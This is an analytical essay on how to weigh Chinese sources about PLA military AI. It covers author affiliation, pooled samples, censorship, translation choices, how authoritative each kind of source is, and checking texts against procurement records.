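Bresnick, for example, attributes the worry about missing combat data to "the scholars", but the note cites only Li's article in the academy's journal. Of the 18 notes that cite Chinese articles in the report's discussion of training data, six cite Li's, and five of those cite nothing else. A later author could easily turn this into "the PLA worries that it lacks combat data", when the evidence is four people writing in a defence supplier's journal.

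The worry is reasonable, and Fedasiuk's earlier sample also contained complaints about data. But the Dalian complaint about paper records is better evidence of a problem inside the PLA, because its authors work at a naval academy and are describing the military's own habits. When both appear in a list of what "experts" say, they look equally strong.

Pooling articles also hides their authors' interests. Bresnick cites the 2020 article "Data Link 2.0: The Victory Maker of Intelligent War" for the view that decentralised networks are harder to disrupt. Judging by the subject, its authors probably came from CETC's data link laboratory. If so, they were promoting their own speciality, and readers should know that. For the sensor article, Bresnick does state the author's position in the industry alliance.

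Another problem is that some of these articles are about the United States. They include Xie and Zhang's article and the one Bresnick cites most often, in 13 notes, which examines how the US military is adopting AI. Some "Chinese concerns" may therefore be summaries of American ones. One of Bresnick's reviewers raised this possibility about a claim that cyberattacks could lead to open war, a prospect Chinese defence analysts rarely discuss. Bresnick tries to separate concerns specific to China from general ones, which helps, but a reader who plans to quote a particular concern should check the article's title first.

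Wang and colleagues' label "PLA publications" can mislead more than "Chinese experts" does, because their list includes general research journals such as *Acta Automatica Sinica*. They justify including each publication on the grounds that it has published several AI articles by PLA-affiliated authors, but that does not make everything in it the PLA's work. They also argue that the sample is representative because its themes match the PLA's stated goals. This is weak support, since a sample can match those goals and still leave out much of what PLA authors write.

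A reader can partly separate the pooled sources by looking up who wrote the articles behind a finding, sorting the writers by employer, and checking whether the finding still holds without the suppliers' articles. Bresnick's finding about distrust of AI seems fairly likely to hold, because no note in that part of the report cites the academy's journal and several of the articles come from law and international relations journals. The finding about training data depends much more on Li.

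### Censorship

None of these studies can include what Chinese authors were afraid to write or what censors removed. Bresnick warns that self-censorship could affect what articles say and that state censorship could remove whole publications. A dated snapshot preserves articles that disappear later, but it can't recover any that were removed before it was taken.

Gaps in the journal literature are difficult to interpret. Wang and colleagues admit that they can't tell why PLA researchers rarely write about some risks. The researchers may not be interested, they may leave the subject to civilians, or they may discuss it in classified or internal journals.

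Censorship probably affects some kinds of criticism more than others. A complaint about poor data or missing standards is also a case for spending more on military AI, which the leadership wants anyway. An argument that the whole programme is a mistake would presumably be harder to publish. Zeng found very few authors who urged caution about adopting AI, but offers a simpler explanation than censorship: people who write about military AI tend to believe in it.

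### What CSET translations provide

CSET also publishes English translations of Chinese documents, each with a short description. Many are government texts, such as a white paper on AI standards and the science ministry's 2019 guidelines for cities that want to set up AI pilot zones. CSET appears not to have published a translation of any CETC document or any article from the academy's journal, so someone who relies on these translations will learn much more about official plans than about what defence suppliers write.

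The most helpful translations include notes on the people involved. When CSET translated the announcement of a ministry group of AI experts, it added public information about every member. A reader of an article by academy staff would want the same information about its writers but has to collect it independently.

Even a good translation involves choices. Bresnick explains that 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", so the translator has to decide from context whether an author fears accidents or hackers. CSET always translates 可解释性 as "explainability", though it can also mean "interpretability", so analysts who see "explainability" throughout CSET's work can't assume that Chinese writers prefer that concept.

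The same phrase can also be translated differently within one study. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi used a racing metaphor, 弯道超车, to describe the opportunity AI offers the PLA. Bresnick's report has "overtake [competitors] on the curve" in the text, "turn sharply to surpass" in one note and "overtake other countries" in another. Someone reading only the English might take these for separate statements.

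Quoting the Chinese alongside the translation is safest for any term an argument depends on. Both Bresnick and Wang et al. print the Chinese titles of most of the articles they cite, so readers can find the originals in CNKI and check who wrote them.

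## Judging whether a text speaks for the Chinese military

An affiliation line shows who employs an author, but an employee, even a colonel, can write as an individual. Six questions help to decide whether a text represents the PLA's position. They work best in this order because the early ones are quick to answer and often enough to decide.

1. Who wrote it? An institution's signature counts for more than a person's, and a serving commander's for more than a retired officer's.
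2. Who was it for? Specialists, the public and customers hear different things, and a text in English usually has foreign readers in mind.
3. Who published it, and who approved it? Clearance by a secrecy office means only that the text gives nothing away.
4. What does the author stand to gain? Suppliers want orders, and researchers want grants.
5. How much of it comes from foreign writing? A Chinese summary of an American plan is mainly evidence about what Chinese authors read.
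6. Does independent evidence agree? It should come from someone with a different employer and a different reason to speak, ideally the buyer.

### The CNA guidelines

For judging whether a text was approved, *Observations on PLA Studies* (Mattis 2015) recommends guidelines from CNA, an American research organisation formerly called the Center for Naval Analyses. Under these guidelines, an authoritative book is likely to have principal editors and an editorial committee instead of named individual authors. Its editors will also have coordinated it across the relevant PLA departments.

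Both signs are useful because they show who could have objected to the text. An officer can sign an essay that nobody else agrees with, but a committee's book has to satisfy the departments whose work it describes, so it is closer to a shared position and probably blander.

In *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* (War on the Rocks, 2015), Mattis compares *The Science of Military Strategy* with *Unrestricted Warfare*. Thirty-five researchers at the Academy of Military Science produced the first book and coordinated it with PLA departments, while two colonels wrote the second as individuals thinking about the future of war. Mattis thinks an analyst who prefers the colonels' book offers little insight into how the PLA has decided to fight.

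The guidelines are less helpful for AI. They describe books, but most Chinese writing on military AI is in articles by named authors, and nearly all of these would fail, including everything in the academy's journal. Analysts can use the guidelines to quickly reject a claim that an article is authoritative, but not to rank one article above another. Mattis also warns that PLA publications often don't distinguish the capabilities and doctrine the military has from those it wants. This can be true of texts written by committees as well as those by individual officers.

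### A ranking of sources

| Rank | Texts | What they can support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Official documents, such as regulations, operational guidelines and defence white papers | What the PLA or the government has adopted or announced |
| 2 | Books from the Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University | What the PLA teaches its officers |
| 3 | Signed articles in the Academy of Military Science's journals | An argument among military researchers |
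| 4 | Commentary in PLA Daily | An idea the PLA was willing to print |
| 5 | Defence companies' journals, including the academy's | What a supplier's staff calculated or argued |

The order reflects a text's authority rather than its accuracy. A paper by radar engineers, for example, is probably a better source on how a radar resists jamming than any strategy textbook.

Official documents carry the most authority, but the most relevant ones are secret. Morris (2026) writes in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* that the PLA has still not released the full text of the trial guidelines on joint operations that the Central Military Commission issued in November 2020. Defence white papers are public, but in War on the Rocks, Mattis advises analysts to use them for basic terms and policies and never for capabilities.

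Analysts disagree about which editions of the PLA's textbooks to trust, and how far. Morris considers the Academy of Military Science's 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* the most authoritative, and thinks the National Defense University's 2020 edition mostly repeats earlier thinking. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026) nevertheless relies on the 2020 edition, along with an American analyst's testimony, for its account of what PLA "doctrine" holds about information. It would be safer to attribute these ideas to a PLA textbook than to doctrine. The main textbook on campaigns dates from 2006, well before the PLA's interest in AI. PLA contacts have suggested to Morris that no new editions of the strategy book are coming.

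Morris ranks *China Military Science* and *Military Art* highest among the journals. Kania used *China Military Science* heavily in 2017, but it no longer seems to be available to the public, so an analyst today would struggle to repeat that part of the work.

Articles in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, may express only their writers' opinions. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, surveyed 52 press articles from October 2017 to December 2020, 69% of them from PLA Daily. Most of the writers wanted humans to stay in command of autonomous systems, while a minority expected machines to replace people completely. Because these opinions differed so much, few of the articles can have stated an official position, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that the ideas may not represent policy. Some PLA Daily articles are more authoritative, such as a series explaining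 a new regulation.

Analysts disagree about whether company journals are worth the effort of reading. Morris complains that many defence-industry journals are so technical that only mathematicians or engineers can understand them. The journals may also become less informative, because in February 2025 China's internet regulator banned the online sharing of undisclosed military information, including defence-industry secrets. Morris says observers are still assessing the effects.

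### How military theory becomes official

The PLA's Regulations on Military Theory Work took effect on 1 March 2026, but the PLA has not released the full text. Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, reconstructs the contents from a Xinhua announcement, a defence ministry spokesperson's explanation and a series in PLA Daily.

As Tang describes the system, units report problems that current theory doesn't solve up the chain of command. Managers then set research projects and either assign them to a suitable unit or open them to competition. Each project goes through initiation, a review of the proposal, the research itself, validation and acceptance. Groups of senior experts, peers and likely users evaluate the results. After that, the PLA still has to turn the theory into operational concepts and doctrine, and then train with them.

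An accepted theory is not yet doctrine, and a published article may never have entered the process that turns theory into doctrine. A project number or an acknowledgement of military funding can help show how closely an article is tied to the military. For example, the most cited of the 140 articles covered in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* is a 2016 paper on the lessons of AlphaGo, co-written by Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University. It had support from what appears to be a military research fund. The funding suggests that somebody in the military wanted the research done, but it doesn't show that the military adopted the paper's conclusions.

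The regulations give outsiders a way to contribute ideas. The PLA plans better channels for independently developed theory, and units are supposed to hold regular exchanges with civilian organisations. Tang doesn't mention a specific role for defence companies. CETC's engineers could presumably submit ideas, but nothing public suggests that they help decide which ones the PLA accepts.

Suppliers aren't the only people who oversell. According to Tang, PLA Daily has criticised military theory research for self-directed agendas and exaggerated results.

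### Is there official guidance on intelligentized warfare yet?

According to Bresnick's study for CSET, the PLA had released no such guidance by June 2024. It probably still hadn't by July 2026, when Morris published a survey of PLA texts that lists no such document. Morris also writes that it is largely unknown how AI and autonomous systems feed into Chinese strategy and campaign planning. The 2026 regulations also direct researchers to study the "winning mechanisms" of intelligentized warfare, which suggests that the PLA does not consider the question settled.

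Official documents do use the word "intelligentization". China's 14th Five-Year Plan, for instance, called for the military to speed it up along with mechanization and informatization, but this is an instruction to modernise and doesn't explain how to fight. The PLA may also have internal guidance, as it does for joint operations.

Analysts can watch which ideas recur. Tang suggests "dissipative warfare", which concerns disorder in enemy forces more than how quickly they lose equipment. PLA Daily discussed it in 2023, 2025 and March 2026. This repetition is better evidence of the military's views than a single essay, but it is still newspaper commentary.

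### A worked example: Wang Li's call to catch up

Jinghan Zeng opens *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* by quoting Wang Li of CETC. Wang describes American research plans and the Third Offset Strategy, a US policy announced in 2014 for keeping a military advantage through new technology, and concludes that China "urgently needs to catch up".

Zeng's note refers to 人工智能在军事领域的渗透与应用思考 ("Penetration and Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Field"), in 科技导报 (*Science & Technology Review*), 2017, volume 35, issue 15, pages 15–19. The English wording is Zeng's.

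Zeng quotes the passage twice. The version at the start of the article omits part of Wang's reasoning, including the line "Being backward means being under the control of others." The later, longer version is better to quote, but Zeng attributes it there only to "one Chinese article", so someone copying it could easily miss that Wang worked for a defence company.

Zeng doesn't say which CETC institute Wang belonged to, so only the article's affiliation line could tie it to the academy. Wang Li is a very common name, so a search for other work by the same person would also need the institute.

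Wang was probably writing for scientists in general. *Ethical thinking on the application of AI in military* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024) came from Dalian Medical University and appeared in the same journal, so the journal is hardly reserved for defence insiders. Nothing in Zeng's account suggests that any PLA department approved Wang's article, and because it has a single named author, it lacks the marks of authority CNA looks for.

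Wang wants China to "vigorously develop military application research of AI technology". CETC earns money from this research. Wang may well have been sincere, but the same request would carry more weight from someone who had to pay for the research.

The American material needs the most care. Wang's case for urgency rests on what the United States was planning, and Fedasiuk found that Chinese authors tended to overestimate American military AI. Analysts also risk counting the same evidence twice. According to Dahm's *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Chinese military authors cite the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as evidence of American ambitions. The same commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI. If a Western analyst then quotes those Chinese authors to confirm that a race is under way, part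 of the evidence originally came from an American report.

A reader who sees only a phrase from a text might also mistake a foreign concept for a Chinese plan. For example, another article that Zeng quotes lists "bee swarms" among the operational concepts the US military had proposed.

The last question is whether independent evidence agrees, and it supports Wang's article fairly well. In 2016 Hu Xiaofeng had already warned that a military that falls behind in intelligentization might never catch up. The State Council's national AI plan of July 2017 also called for using AI in military command and defence equipment. But Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that bringing AI into the PLA could cause "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

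The article shows at most that in 2017 a CETC employee, writing in a general science journal, used American plans to argue that China urgently needed more research on military AI. Hu, though only one professor, is the better source for the claim that someone inside the PLA felt the same urgency.

### Should analysts read engineers or officials?

Some analysts doubt this literature is worth much. Shephard Media's *Insight* quotes Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford University, as calling Chinese academic writing on AI and the revolution in military affairs "largely abstract and speculative". Judging by the passages Zeng quotes, Wang's article fits this description fairly well.

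Fedasiuk's 2020 study for CSET works as a reply, although it wasn't written as one. Fedasiuk notes that studies relying on leaders' speeches and official plans invite the criticism that such statements are "cheap talk", meaning that they have no consequences for the speaker and so reveal little about what anyone will do. Fedasiuk therefore suggests also reading work by officers, engineers and academics who deal with military AI day to day.

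This is a good reason to read engineers, but their articles can be empty talk too. Wang risks very little by writing that AI will transform war, and CETC might gain from it. The main test is whether the author is reporting on work, because other specialists can check a paper that describes a system, a test and an error rate. A five-page essay on the future of war gives them nothing to check, even if an engineer wrote it. Ding's criticism is strongest against the essays, which are the articles people most like to quote.

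### Checking a text against purchases

Buying things costs money, so purchase records are a useful check on both officials and engineers. CSET has published three large studies of them.

In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) found 343 AI-related contracts among 18,354 public equipment contracts from April to November 2020, or about 1.9%. The PLA's service branches awarded only about a fifth of the 18,354 contracts. State-owned defence companies, regional commands, and research and teaching institutions under the Central Military Commission awarded the rest. A "PLA contract" in this data may therefore be one defence company buying from another, so it's worth checking the buyer's name before citing one as evidence of what the military wants.

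McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. CETC won 90 of the contracts, more than any other state-owned company, though the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92. Most contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that list a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000.

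The 90 contracts include those won by CETC's subsidiaries, so the total doesn't show how many the academy won. CETC's 54th Research Institute won seven, including one for a drone control simulator and another for software that combines data from different sources. Contracts like these make it more plausible that CETC's engineers know what the PLA wants, but not that they speak for it.

Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 requests for proposal from 2023 and 2024. In one of them, the PLA asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The request is much better evidence of military interest in coordinating drones than anything a CETC engineer told a reporter, but it doesn't show that the PLA has such a system.

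Many of the requests concern collecting and combining data, which is consistent with the worries about data in the academy's journal. But a military can want more data for many reasons, so the requests don't confirm the complaint that China lacks combat data.

A contract is one step closer to capability than a request, but the supplier still has to deliver something that works, and the PLA then has to buy enough of it and train people to use it. Fedasiuk and colleagues go as far as to write that awards signal "supply and, ultimately, capability". Probasco and colleagues are more careful, writing that they have no information on how the requested systems perform in tests or operations.

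Purchases are also weak evidence of doctrine, because a unit can buy a tool to test whether it is useful before anyone has decided how to fight with it. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which looks a lot like experimentation. A military with a settled doctrine for AI would probably also place larger and longer orders, although it might not advertise them.

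The public record is also incomplete and could mislead analysts about CETC. About a quarter of the 2020 procurement notices were confidential or secret. The PLA published the later requests partly to attract companies that had never worked with it, so they may leave out work the PLA gives directly to established suppliers.

The requests are also hard to verify. The originals are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues leave out citations to individual documents because of their sensitivity. A reader who wants to know which unit asked for the 80-aircraft system has to write to them.
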